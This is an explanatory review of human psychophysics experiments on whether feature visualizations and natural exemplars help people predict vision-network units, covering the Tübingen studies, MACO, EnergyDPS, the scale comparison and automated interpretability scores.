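# How Roland Zimmermann's human studies of interpretability were received

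## The first two experiments and the comments that linked them, 2020 to 2021

Roland Zimmermann is a machine-learning researcher who ran a series of experiments on interpretability between 2020 and 2023 with Judy Borowski, Wieland Brendel and others at the University of Tübingen in Germany. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside neural networks. They often explain a part of an image-recognition network by showing a picture that makes the part respond strongly, and the Tübingen group measured whether such pictures help people. Participants studied the pictures and then predicted which of two new images would get the stronger response. Synthetic pictures, a standard tool of the field, helped less than ordinary photographs in the first experiment and about as much in the second. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann,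 Klein and Brendel (2023) tested nine networks and found the newer and larger ones no easier to understand than an old one.

### Units and the pictures that explain them

The networks in these experiments are mostly convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which process an image in a stack of layers, each with many channels. A channel applies one small filter at every position of its input, producing a map of how well each position matches the filter. Zimmermann's group treated each channel as one detector, a *unit*, and averaged its map into a single number, the unit's *activation* for that image. One unit may have a high activation for striped textures, another for dog heads. These preferences emerge in training, so researchers have to find out afterwards what each unit responds to.

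The obvious method is to run a large set of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most, called *natural exemplars*. The other method, *feature visualization*, makes a new image by starting from random noise and changing the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. In the simplest version, each step replaces the image x with x + η∇a(x), where a(x) is the unit's activation for x, the gradient ∇a(x) is the change in pixels that raises the activation fastest, and η is a small step size.

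Without constraints, the procedure mostly produces noise that activates the unit but means nothing to a person. Practitioners therefore may penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, shift and rotate the image slightly between steps so that only robust patterns survive, or add a second model trained on photographs. Stronger constraints make the image more realistic, but they also make it harder to tell which of its contents come from the unit and which from the constraints.

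In *Feature Visualization*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah and colleagues (2017) gave a reason to use optimized images rather than rely on photographs: optimization "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes." The Tübingen group later tested this claim. Suppose that a unit responds to dogs' eyes. Its natural exemplars will show whole dog faces, because eyes come with faces, and a viewer cannot tell which of the two matters. An optimized image has no reason to contain a face unless the face itself raises the activation. If it shows only eyes, the viewer learns that the unit responds to the eyes, which the photographs could not show.

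Olah and colleagues still granted that dataset examples have a "big advantage" in diversity, since one can look at images across the whole range of activations, while optimization tends to give one extreme case. One of their own examples shows how a single optimized image can mislead. The optimized image for one unit contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When they optimized several images at once and pushed them to differ, some had no eyes, and fur texture looked like the better guess. The dataset photographs broadly confirmed this, and included a spoon similar in colour and texture to dog fur.

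Olah and colleagues also showed a unit that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. They took such *polysemantic* units, which respond to several unrelated things, as a sign that single neurons may be the wrong thing to study. A later hypothesis, *superposition*, holds that a network stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units, which would explain why polysemantic units exist. Freiesleben (2023), also at Tübingen, reviewed the research and concluded that networks may well learn both human and non-human concepts, but that the evidence is against individual units representing them. In every experiment below, people may therefore fail to predict a unit's response either because the picture is poor or because the unit doesn't represent anything simple.

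### The laboratory experiment

By 2020 many papers relied on feature visualizations, and critics had begun to ask whether the attractive published examples were typical and whether the constraints shaped their appearance more than the network did. Nobody had measured how well the images helped people understand units in the middle of a network. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using methods from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures perception under controlled conditions. They presented the work in 2021 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They studied Inception V1, the network that Olah and colleagues had used, which was trained on labelled photographs from the ImageNet dataset.

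In each trial, the participant saw a screen with nine images on the right that strongly activated a unit and nine on the left that activated it very weakly. These were the *reference images*. In the centre were two photographs, the *query images*, one from the top of the unit's activation range and one from the bottom. The participant had to pick the one that belonged with the images on the right, and clicked a number from 1 to 3 to show how confident they were. The correct answer then appeared. Because this is a *forced-choice task* with two options, someone who guesses blindly is right 50% of the time on average.

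Ten people took part in the main comparison. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic reference images and 92% with photographs, which were included only as a baseline. With no references, participants were close to chance, so they could not reliably infer the answer from the query images alone. Photographs also made people more confident and, on correct trials, about 3.7 seconds faster. The advantage of photographs over synthetic images held in most layers of the network.

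A second round with 23 people varied how the references appeared. With a single strongly activating image, the way many publications present a unit, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. The round also repeated the first round's full display. Accuracy with photographs was 91%, almost exactly as before, but accuracy with synthetic images dropped from 82% to 72%, which widened the gap from ten points to nineteen. The advantage of photographs therefore looks solid, but the 82% figure for synthetic images depends a good deal on who took part.

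The evidence did not support attributing the result to participants' lack of training in reading feature visualizations, or to units too obscure for any picture to help much. The 23 participants included laypeople and experts, and Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups, although "expert" covered anyone familiar with CNNs, even if they had never worked with feature visualizations. The researchers also tested units they had picked for being easy to interpret, most of them from the 2017 article's overview. Accuracy rose slightly but not significantly, and participants still did better with photographs. This test had ten participants, enough to detect a large benefit from hand-picking but possibly too few to detect a moderate one.

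Some participants found certain synthetic images intuitive, others did not recognise any concept in them, and a few called them exhausting. When the researchers went through the material unit by unit, they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer. Easy units tended to have reference images with clear object parts or shapes.

A harder objection is that the comparison was unfair, because the query images were photographs and this gave reference photographs an advantage. Borowski and colleagues anticipated this and replied that such explanations are meant to tell people how a network behaves on real images. They added that advocates of optimized images consider it a strength that these images don't have to look like photographs. If that freedom captures more precisely what a unit responds to, it should help people predict the unit's behaviour on photographs.

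This is a sound defence of the practical conclusion, because somebody who wants to know which photographs will activate a unit is better off looking at photographs. It is a much weaker answer to the causal argument of 2017. The authors explained on the first study's project page that a trial comes down to asking which central image is more similar to those on the right. In the earlier example of the unit for dogs' eyes, a participant who has seen nine dog faces will correctly choose the query image with a dog in it, without knowing whether the eye or the face produced the activation. Participants can therefore score well by using the shortcut that Olah and colleagues had warned about.

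### From comments to a second experiment

The follow-up study addressed this gap, and the idea for it came from outside the group. In the statement of contributions to *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues write that the plan to test causal understanding was "born out of several reviewer and audience comments" on the first paper. On the second study's project page, they thank "the reviewers and commenters (e.g. Chris Olah)" for stimulating the work, but they do not say what Olah's comment was. Olah, the leading advocate of feature visualization, had already helped with the first study by answering questions about the method over Slack.

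Thomas Wallis, a vision scientist in the group, had the first idea for the design. It is based on a common view of causation, in which a person who knows what causes a unit to activate should be able to say what happens to the activation when part of the image disappears.

To build a trial, the researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered part of it with a square of 90 by 90 pixels, filled with the average colour of the area beneath. They tried the square in every possible position and kept two copies of the photograph, one with the square where it lowered the activation most and one with the square where the activation stayed highest. The participant saw nine reference images, the intact photograph and the two copies, and had to choose the copy with the higher activation. For the dog's-eye unit, the right choice is the copy in which the eyes remain visible. Knowing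 that the unit is related to dogs is no longer enough, because both copies show the same dog.

More than 300 people (323) did the task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people complete small jobs for pay. The instructions left out neural networks altogether and spoke of images that a machine "favored." Each person saw only one of five kinds of reference:

- synthetic images from feature visualization
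- natural exemplars
- a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images
- photographs with everything blurred except the patch that mattered most to the unit
- no reference images

Fifty participants per condition each answered 18 main trials, on units from nine layers of Inception V1.

People chose correctly in 60% of trials without references and in 66 to 68% with any kind of reference. (For the synthetic images, the published abstract gives 68% and the body of the paper 67%.) Only the condition without references differed significantly from the rest. Even people who saw the blurred photographs, which highlighted the decisive patch, did no better than those who saw other references.

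To explain how participants who saw only the query images reached 60%, Zimmermann and colleagues tested several rules that a person could follow without knowing anything about the unit. Choosing the copy in which the main object remains more visible gives 63%, as does choosing the copy whose square hides the less varied patch, such as a piece of blue sky. The full set of reference images therefore improved accuracy by about seven points over no references and about four over either rule.

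This result is worse for the 2017 claim than that of the first experiment, where photographs did better on a task that suited them. The researchers designed the second task around the supposed strength of synthetic images, yet those images showed no advantage. Still, the experiment only failed to find a difference, and each average has an uncertainty of three to five points. The data make a large advantage for synthetic images unlikely, but an advantage of a few points remains possible.

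The task itself may also have reduced the differences between conditions. Accuracy was close to chance or just above it for most units, clearly below chance for one, and very high for a handful, such as one that seemed to respond to a combination of yellow and black. People tended to do better when the activations of the two copies were far apart. When the activations were nearly the same, even a perfect explanation could hardly have helped, so such trials shrink any measured difference between good and bad references. The averages of 66 to 68% combine these trials with trials on units that people could learn something about.

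The researchers measured how often two participants agreed on the same trial using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.40 at most, and people who had seen only synthetic images were relatively inconsistent with each other. The researchers suspect this is because people are used to photographs and so draw similar conclusions from them, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

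In her doctoral thesis, *Toward Understanding Visual Perception in Machines with Human Psychophysics* (2022), Borowski concluded from both studies that people can learn what a unit responds to from feature visualizations, but that other images, such as photographs, are also useful and sometimes more so. She also drew the methodological lesson that different claims "have to match the experiment." The two studies illustrate this, since the first had barely addressed the causal claim.

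### Whether the crowdworkers tried

When every condition in a study gives nearly the same score, readers may suspect that the participants were not paying attention. Paid online workers have an incentive to click through quickly, and if enough of them did, any real difference between the conditions would appear smaller.

Zimmermann and colleagues set five checks before collecting the data and excluded anyone who failed any of them. Participants who saw reference images had to get all four practice trials in a block right within a limited number of attempts. They also had to pass trials with an obvious answer hidden among the real ones, avoid choosing the same side nearly every time, and spend a minimum time on the instructions and on the whole experiment. The remaining participants took between about four and nine seconds per trial, and longer when they had reference images to look at, so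 random clicking seems unlikely.

The group also repeated the first study's laboratory task on Mechanical Turk, using some of the original units. Participants again did better with photographs than with synthetic images, so online workers were attentive enough to reveal a difference between the two when there was one.

Zimmermann and Borowski then did the occlusion task themselves, all 18 trials for all ten sets of images in all five conditions. They knew the design and the network and had every reason to concentrate, yet they scored only 1 to 6% better than the crowdworkers. This is the best answer to the objection that careless participants had hidden a benefit of synthetic images. Such a benefit should have appeared in Zimmermann and Borowski's results, but their scores varied about as little across the kinds of reference as the crowdworkers' did.

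One version of the objection still stands. Some researchers spend months studying the visualizations of a single network, comparing them with photographs and with the units of neighbouring layers, and may learn to read them in a way that nobody could from seeing nine images for a few seconds. Neither experiment tested such researchers under those conditions. But any benefit would then come from the long investigation as a whole and could not be attributed to the images alone.

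### What the authors left open

Zimmermann and colleagues call their task the first quantitative test of whether feature visualizations support causal understanding, and say that other tests are possible. The square that covered part of each image had a fixed size and shape, so it could not trace the outline of an eye or remove a texture that runs across the whole image, and it often covered the decisive part only roughly. With a more precise intervention, detailed knowledge of the unit might have helped participants more. The study also sampled few units, all from Inception V1, and tested only one method of making synthetic images, with settings from 2017.

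The laboratory study also has limits. The researchers wanted an upper bound on how much the pictures can help, so they took the query images from the extreme ends of each unit's range. Most images a network receives will fall in the middle of that range, where responses are presumably harder to predict. The researchers also warned that success at this task does not show whether the pictures help with others, such as comparing two networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel studied other networks in 2023, and other researchers later tested the forced-choice task itself.

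## Attempts to improve feature visualization and new doubts about it, 2021 to 2026

Both Tübingen experiments used feature visualizations made with settings from 2017, so better images might still have helped people more. Thomas Fel, a computer scientist at Brown University and in Toulouse, worked with several colleagues to develop a method for making such images, called MACO, which they described in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023). They tested it on the Tübingen occlusion task, in which participants choose between two copies of a photograph with different parts covered.

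### What MACO holds fixed

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad, low-frequency changes in brightness to fine, high-frequency detail. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. The 2017 method adjusts both. When Fel and colleagues applied it to a vision transformer (ViT), a newer type of network than the CNNs of the Tübingen studies, the resulting images contained far more high-frequency energy than photographs do. This looks like noise to a person. Fel and colleagues did not see the problem in older networks.

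MACO varies only the phase of each wave. The researchers first calculate the average magnitude r of each wave over a large set of photographs. They then search for the phases φ that make the image x = F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)) activate the unit most, where F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. Because the magnitudes stay fixed at these averages, the search can't fill the image with fine noise. Phase is the better part to vary because people in older perception experiments recognised objects mainly by phase.

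The method also avoids image generators trained on photographs, whose contribution to the picture is hard to separate from the network's. The average magnitude it uses instead contributes much less. MACO can add a transparency mask, which fades out the parts of the image that the optimization barely changed.

### The human study of MACO

Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people on Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed the answers of 174. They excluded the other 17 for scoring significantly below chance, a rule that raises the averages but has no obvious reason to favour MACO. Each participant saw one of four kinds of reference:

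- images made with the 2017 method
- MACO images with the transparency mask
- MACO images without the mask
- no reference images

Each participant completed 57 trials, one for each of 19 units in each of three networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT. Participants chose correctly more often with either version of MACO than with the 2017 images or with no references. The mask did not help significantly. The ViT was the hardest network to predict.

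The researchers show the accuracies only in a chart and report the differences as log-odds, which can be converted to percentages by assuming a baseline accuracy. Compared with no references, MACO multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2 with the mask and 2.5 without it. Someone who would be right in 60% of trials without references would therefore be right in about 75% with the mask or 79% without it. The 2017 images would take the same person to about 66%. That gain was not statistically significant, but it roughly agrees with the six to eight points that the Tübingen group measured for the old method. The improvement from MACO looks substantial.

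However, all 19 units were in the output layer, where each unit stands for one class of object in the training data, such as llama, broccoli or cowboy boot. This made the task much easier. In a pilot with 42 people, Fel and colleagues placed the covering squares as the Tübingen group had, and participants without references chose correctly 83% of the time, because the square in one of the two copies often covered only background. For the main study they moved that square onto another object or a different part of the same object. This removed the clue, but a participant who recognises a llama in the reference images still only has to find the copy that shows more of the llama. The Tübingen experiments used units in the middle of a network, which come without such labels and may be polysemantic.

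The study also had no condition with natural exemplars, so its results can't refute the Tübingen finding that photographs help at least as much as synthetic images. Fel and colleagues suggest that photographs did better in the first experiment because earlier visualizations lacked realism and were used on their own. They call MACO a first step towards fixing this. A fifth group of participants, with photographs as references, would have shown how MACO's images compare with photographs.

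They also concede that a realistic image need not be a good explanation. If a network relies on something odd, the image that reveals it may have to look unlike a photograph. Their measurements on another transformer show this tension. MACO crops the image at random and adds noise during the search. Without these steps, the activation of the output units rose from about 5 to about 12, but the images looked less like photographs.

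### Doubts about what the images can explain

While Fel's group was improving the method, members of the Tübingen group were developing a more basic criticism. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) questions whether feature visualizations can be reliable at all. Zimmermann is a joint first author, and Robert Geirhos and Wieland Brendel had also worked on both earlier experiments, so the paper extends the group's own criticism rather than independently confirming it. The team thanks Olah, among others, for discussions and feedback.

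They first show that someone who can modify a network can make its feature visualizations show almost anything while hardly changing its behaviour on photographs. Most networks haven't been tampered with in this way, so they then examine an ordinary one, Inception V1.

If the feature visualization of an output unit for cats explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the preceding layers as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues tested this layer by layer with a rank correlation, which compares how the units rank by strength of response. They scaled the result so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 in about the first two thirds of the network, and their scores increased only in the last third.

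A reviewer asked whether this happened only because synthetic images are unlike anything in the training data. The researchers repeated the analysis with baselines from two other collections of photographs, one with no ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled each other more than visualizations resembled photographs, except in the last few layers. This rules out unfamiliar subjects as the explanation but not unfamiliar style, since both collections consist of photographs. Drawings or paintings of cats might also take a different path through the early layers, but that wouldn't make them useless as pictures of cats.

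An image that isolates a cause should differ from photographs to some degree, because it leaves out what merely accompanies the cause. Geirhos and colleagues accept such differences for simple features but expect similarity in the middle and later layers, where units respond to parts of objects. The lack of similarity across so many layers is hard to reconcile with the idea that the images show how the network processes photographs. The test covered only the 2017 method and the output units of one network, so it doesn't show how MACO would perform.

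### What a maximum reveals about a function

The other doubt is mathematical, and better optimization would not remove it. Geirhos and colleagues treat a unit as a function f that assigns an activation f(x) to every image x. At best, feature visualization finds the images with the highest and lowest activation. Someone who understands the unit should then be able to predict f(x) for a new image.

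An example simplified from their proof shows the difficulty. In it, images differ only in x, the fraction of the image that fur covers. Unit A's activation stays at 0 until fur covers half of the image, then rises steadily to 1, so f(x) = max(0, 2x − 1). Unit B's activation rises steadily from 0, reaches 1 when fur covers half of the image, and stays there, so f(x) = min(1, 2x).

| Share of fur, x | Activation of unit A | Activation of unit B |
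|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

An image without fur gives the lowest activation for both units, and an image full of fur gives the highest, so the two units can have identical visualizations. (The flat stretches create ties for lowest and highest, but a very slight slope would remove them.) But at x = 0.5, one unit is inactive and the other is at its maximum. A viewer who sees only the visualizations must make the same prediction for both units, so the prediction will be off by at least 0.5 for one of them, which is no better than always guessing 0.5.

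The theorem generalises this to any unit and any way of predicting activations from its extremes. There is always a function with the same extremes for which the largest error is at least half of the unit's range. This is true for neural networks in general, and also if the viewer knows that the function never changes direction, as in the example. The viewer can't even be sure whether the activation for a new image will be closer to the maximum or to the minimum. The researchers prove that reliable prediction is possible only for very simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable.

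The theorem is about the worst case, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often ordinary training produces units that mislead people in this way. They also point out that the theorem applies to natural exemplars, so it gives no reason to prefer photographs from the top of a unit's range. Photographs from the middle of the range could help, because a single image half covered in fur, shown with its activation, would let people tell unit A from unit B. Olah and colleagues had granted this advantage of dataset examples in 2017.

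Geirhos and colleagues argue that the theorem can be reconciled with the first Tübingen experiment, in which people who saw synthetic images did much better than chance, because it rules out only a guarantee of success. People may still succeed in particular cases if their expectations happen to suit the units of a trained network. But for every function that a person interprets correctly, there is another with the same visualizations that the person would misinterpret, and nobody knows how to tell in advance which one they are looking at. The experiment also made the task easier by taking the query images from the two ends of each unit's range. For both units in the table, a participant who compares images with 5% and 95% fur will choose correctly without knowing how the unit responds to amounts in between.

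If simple functions are easier to interpret, people should do better on units that behave more simply. The researchers tested this using human scores for 84 units of Inception V1 from the 2023 study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel. They optimized photographs to activate each unit more and measured how sharply the direction of change turned between steps. People scored higher on units with smaller turns at the start (a rank correlation of −0.36). The correlation weakened over the full optimization, and a second measure of simplicity showed no relation to the scores, so the results only weakly support the theory.

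Geirhos and colleagues give practical advice that is milder than their paper's title. On their conference poster, they recommend using feature visualization to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them.

### Faults that no photograph shows

Synthetic images also have an advantage in exploration that the Tübingen tasks could not measure. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that a collection of photographs can only show how a network responds to what is in the collection. They tested this argument by planting faults in a network, training it to give a wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appeared, for instance to label any image with a fork in it as a cicada. Participants then looked at synthetic images made from the network and tried to pick the trigger from eight options.

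The study involved 1,000 people and 12 planted faults. Images made with the 2017 method were among the least helpful of the nine kinds tested. But a variant of feature visualization in which a small network draws the image was among the most helpful, so the poor result does not apply to the whole approach. People identified the right trigger no more than half of the time with any single method, compared with 12.5% by guessing.

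Casper and colleagues cite the first Tübingen study only once, as evidence that synthetic images have limits. They use this to motivate a new method, which starts from synthetic images and then looks for similar patches of real photographs that fool the network. The new method was among the most helpful methods in their experiment. The experiment shows why someone might accept the Tübingen findings and keep working on synthetic images, though it doesn't test those findings.

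### Realistic images from a diffusion model

The most recent of these methods goes much further towards realism than MACO. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) introduce EnergyDPS in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. It uses a diffusion model to turn noise into a realistic picture in many small steps, and nudges the picture towards a higher activation at each step. The aim is to draw images with a probability proportional to p(x)·e^(βs(x)), where p(x) is how likely x is as a natural image, s(x) is the activation and β sets the strength of the nudge. The images should then look natural and activate the chosen part of the network.

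The researchers applied EnergyDPS to DINOv3, a recent vision network. They studied features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of single units. An SAE is a small network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active features in a large dictionary. They compared EnergyDPS with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce images that activate a feature.

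Four people and two AI models judged 100 randomly chosen features. For each feature and method, they saw four images without the method's name, described what the images had in common, and scored the clarity of the shared concept from 1 to 4.

| Method | Human raters | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-flash-lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

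EnergyDPS scored highest with both the human raters and the two AI models, and the raters' descriptions of its images also agreed most. It led by about a point in the human scores alone, so the result doesn't depend on the AI raters, although four people are a small sample.

The raters judged whether the images conveyed a clear concept, not whether it was the right one. They did not have to predict how DINOv3 would respond to a new image, the kind of prediction the Tübingen tasks required. This matters more for EnergyDPS than for MACO because EnergyDPS uses a diffusion model, which tends to produce recognisable things whatever the feature responds to. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural-looking evidence that the network uses. Fel's group had avoided trained image generators for a similar reason.

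The raters did not score natural photographs either, although Zhou and colleagues had the four ImageNet photographs that most strongly activated each feature and used those activations to set the target for all three methods. Zhou and colleagues showed that EnergyDPS makes clearer pictures than MACO, but it is still unknown whether those pictures are more useful than the photographs, which is the question Borowski and colleagues asked in 2020.

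## The finding that scale does not help, and its use by safety researchers and automated scoring, 2023 to 2024

The first two Tübingen experiments tested only Inception V1 (also called GoogLeNet), a network from 2014. By 2023 the best vision networks were much larger and were trained on far more images. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested whether the units of these networks had also become easier to understand.

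There were two reasons to expect scale to make networks easier to interpret. Networks trained on more data make decisions that agree more closely with people's, so they may rely on features that people recognise. Larger networks have more units, so they have less need for superposition and could represent each feature with its own unit.

### Nine networks compared

The nine networks ranged in size from Inception V1, with 6.8 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. To study the effect of data, the researchers included two versions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and two of ViT-B, a vision transformer. One version of each was trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, the other on 400 million images from the web. The web-trained versions also used a different training method, so these pairs don't completely isolate the effect of the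 amount of data. A third ResNet-50 was trained to resist adversarial changes, small alterations to an image that fool ordinary networks.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk did the forced-choice task from the 2020 laboratory study, with either photographs or synthetic images as references. For the main comparison, the researchers drew 84 units at random from each network and collected 30 valid answers per unit for each kind of reference. In total, more than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses on 767 units. The researchers analyzed only the 76,000 responses that passed every quality check.

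With natural exemplars, people chose correctly in about 80% of trials, and no network scored higher than Inception V1. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, scored lower. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant.

Synthetic images helped less than photographs for all seven networks on which the group tried them. The group left out the two transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make feature visualizations for them. Feature visualization can produce meaningless patterns, but robust networks should be less prone to them. People who saw synthetic images did significantly better on the robust ResNet-50 than on any other network except Inception V1, though photographs were still far more helpful for the robust network.

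The results did not support the first reason for optimism. The researchers compared the interpretability scores with each network's accuracy on ImageNet, which ranged from about 60% to 85%, and with a benchmark of how closely its decisions resemble people's. With photographs, neither measure was related to the scores. With synthetic images, the scores fell as accuracy rose.

The task doesn't measure superposition, so it is harder to say what the results mean for it. A larger network might use its extra units to store additional features instead of separating the ones it already had. Later layers scored higher than early ones in the two web-trained networks, but this pattern was much weaker in the versions trained on ImageNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel suggest that large datasets may make later layers clearer and early ones less clear, which an average over the whole network would hide.

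Two features of the design limit the comparison. The group chose the number of units to detect a difference of ten percentage points, which they considered the smallest that matters in practice, so the study could easily have missed a smaller benefit of scale. They also took Inception V1's units only from the last layer of each building block, as in their earlier work, but took those of the other convolutional networks from a wider range of layers. If the units in those last layers are unusually easy to interpret, Inception V1 had an advantage.

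### What happens with less extreme images

A score of 80% also depends on how the researchers chose the query images. For each unit, they set aside the 180 photographs that activated it most as possible reference images and took the strongly activating query images from the next 20. All 200 come from the extreme end of a collection of over a million photographs.

The group therefore repeated the task with less extreme query images for two networks, the standard ResNet-50 and the web-trained one. In the medium version, the strongly activating query came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, so about 10,000 photographs in a million would activate the unit more strongly. Accuracy with synthetic references fell close to the chance level of 50%, and accuracy with photographs also fell steeply. The researchers plot the scores without listing them and call the drop "drastic." They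 tested only photographs with queries from the 95th and 85th percentiles, and accuracy fell further. Units that were easy in the original task did not reliably stay easy.

The harder queries might be unfair to the explanations if a unit responds most strongly to one thing and moderately to another, because the reference images still came from the extremes. The researchers looked at the activations of 15 units from Inception V1 and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. They concluded that the harder and easier queries reflect the same kind of behaviour. But a unit that responds strongly to cats and moderately to cars could also have a smooth distribution, so this check can't rule out the problem.

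Either way, the result matters for anyone who wants to use such pictures to predict what a network will do. Geirhos and colleagues had argued mathematically that the extremes of a unit's range do not necessarily show how it behaves in between. In this study, people who had seen the extremes did much worse when tested only slightly below them.

### Olah's curve of interpretability

Olah had suggested a more hopeful view of scale. He drew a curve for a talk in about 2017 in which very simple models are easy to understand, somewhat stronger ones are confusing, and models closer to human ability are clear again because they have learned crisper concepts. Beyond that point, models become harder to understand again. The first dip became known as the "valley of confused abstractions."

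*Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, a thread on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, asks whether the curve also describes language models. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of such models, doubted it. In an exchange quoted in the opening post, he pointed out that single-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones, whereas Olah had found tiny image models very hard to interpret.

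Olah replied that people shouldn't take the graph too seriously and called it a "vague intuition." He based it on image models he had looked at himself:

- A model that recognises handwritten digits without any hidden layer is easy to understand.
- Adding one hidden layer makes it very hard.
- Large convolutional networks trained on small images are perhaps slightly easier.
- AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, is noticeably clearer.
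- Inception V1 is clearer still.

He offered several explanations. Weak models may be unable to express the right concept and use a messy mixture of rules of thumb instead, which was the original idea behind the curve. They may also overfit, by learning quirks of their training examples, or store more features in superposition. Overfitting could cause superposition, since a feature that detects one very specific case is rarely active and so can share units with other features with little interference. The pattern might also be peculiar to vision models, or to the ones he studied. Olah suspected a mixture of these, and thought superposition was the main factor in language models.

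The Tübingen data cover only part of this curve. Olah's list ends with Inception V1, and the 2023 comparison begins there, so it includes none of the weaker networks needed to check whether the valley exists. Networks did not keep getting clearer after Inception V1, which counts against the curve continuing to rise through the networks of the following decade. The result is consistent with clarity levelling off or peaking around Inception V1, and Olah never said where the peak should be.

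Another commenter in the thread suggested that the curve might reappear if its vertical axis showed the total amount of a model's ability that people can understand, instead of the proportion. The Tübingen scores are averages over units, so they are closer to a proportion. If people do equally well on the units of two networks and one network has ten times as many units, it has about ten times as many that people can understand. The 2023 result is therefore compatible with the total growing as networks get larger.

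None of the participants worked through these points. A later commenter linked *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* as a "somewhat relevant" new paper and pasted in its abstract and conclusion, but did not explain how it related to the curve.

### How far safety researchers took up the studies

Funding is a stronger link to AI safety than this comment. The project page for the 2023 study acknowledges support for Brendel from Open Philanthropy, which has funded much AI safety research. The wider machine-learning community also noticed the study, which the NeurIPS conference selected as a spotlight paper.

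Two large surveys of mechanistic interpretability make little use of the experiments. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) includes the 2021 occlusion study in its reference list, but not the 2023 study of scale. One of its open questions is whether researchers can improve on the dataset examples that activate a part of a network most. This makes dataset examples the standard to beat, which is consistent with the Tübingen results, but citing the 2021 study doesn't show that those results shaped the question.

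Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, do not cite the human studies by Borowski or Zimmermann. Their survey deals mainly with language models, which may explain the omission. They credit the feature visualization articles of Olah and others with helping to lay the foundation of the field. They propose measuring whether people predict a model's behaviour better with an explanation than without one, a comparison that Borowski's group had made for image networks in 2020.

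Neither survey disputes the finding about scale or builds on it. Researchers who wanted to replace the human participants used the study much more, because it came with data.

### Replacing the participants with a similarity measure

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel released all the human responses they had collected as a dataset called ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability. They hoped that others would use it to develop automatic measures of interpretability, and that developers could then train networks to score well on them. Human testing is too expensive for this. The group estimated that testing all of the roughly seven thousand units in Inception V1 alone would cost about $25,000. They tried two simple predictors, how concentrated a unit's response is within an image and how rarely the unit is active, but neither was meaningfully related to the human scores.

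Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, replaced the human participants with a measure of image similarity. Zimmermann and Brendel shared the data from the original human study, which Klindt and colleagues say cost $12,000. The artificial participant compares each query image with the nine strongly activating reference images and chooses the query with the closest match. It judges similarity with LPIPS, which compares how a trained network represents two images.

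Klindt and colleagues checked its choices against human choices for four parts of a ResNet-50. Agreement was reasonable only in the early layers, where it reached 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They called this a good first proxy and restricted their further analysis of the network to an early layer.

Klindt and colleagues then used image similarity to test an idea that follows from superposition, that some combinations of units, called directions, should be clearer than any single unit. They sorted images into clusters with similar patterns of activation and took one direction from each cluster. They scored every unit and direction by how similar its five most strongly activating images were to each other. The directions scored higher than both the units and the features of a simple sparse autoencoder.

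This is only weak evidence for superposition. No people judged the directions, and the network in this test was trained on small images in ten classes, unlike the networks in the human data. Clustering also tends to group images that look alike, and the score is higher for such groups. The researchers found a similar gap between units and directions in untrained networks, so some of the advantage must come from the images or the network's design rather than from training.

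### A score for 70 million units

Klindt then worked with the Tübingen group on a better substitute. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) used DreamSim, an image-similarity measure that its developers had tuned to match human judgments.

Their *machine interpretability score* imitates the forced-choice task. Let E⁺ be the strongly activating reference images and E⁻ the weakly activating ones. For a query image q, the method computes its average similarity to each set, s(q, E⁺) and s(q, E⁻), and takes the difference:

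Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

It does this for the correct query q⁺ and the wrong one q⁻, and turns the result into a probability of choosing correctly:

p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

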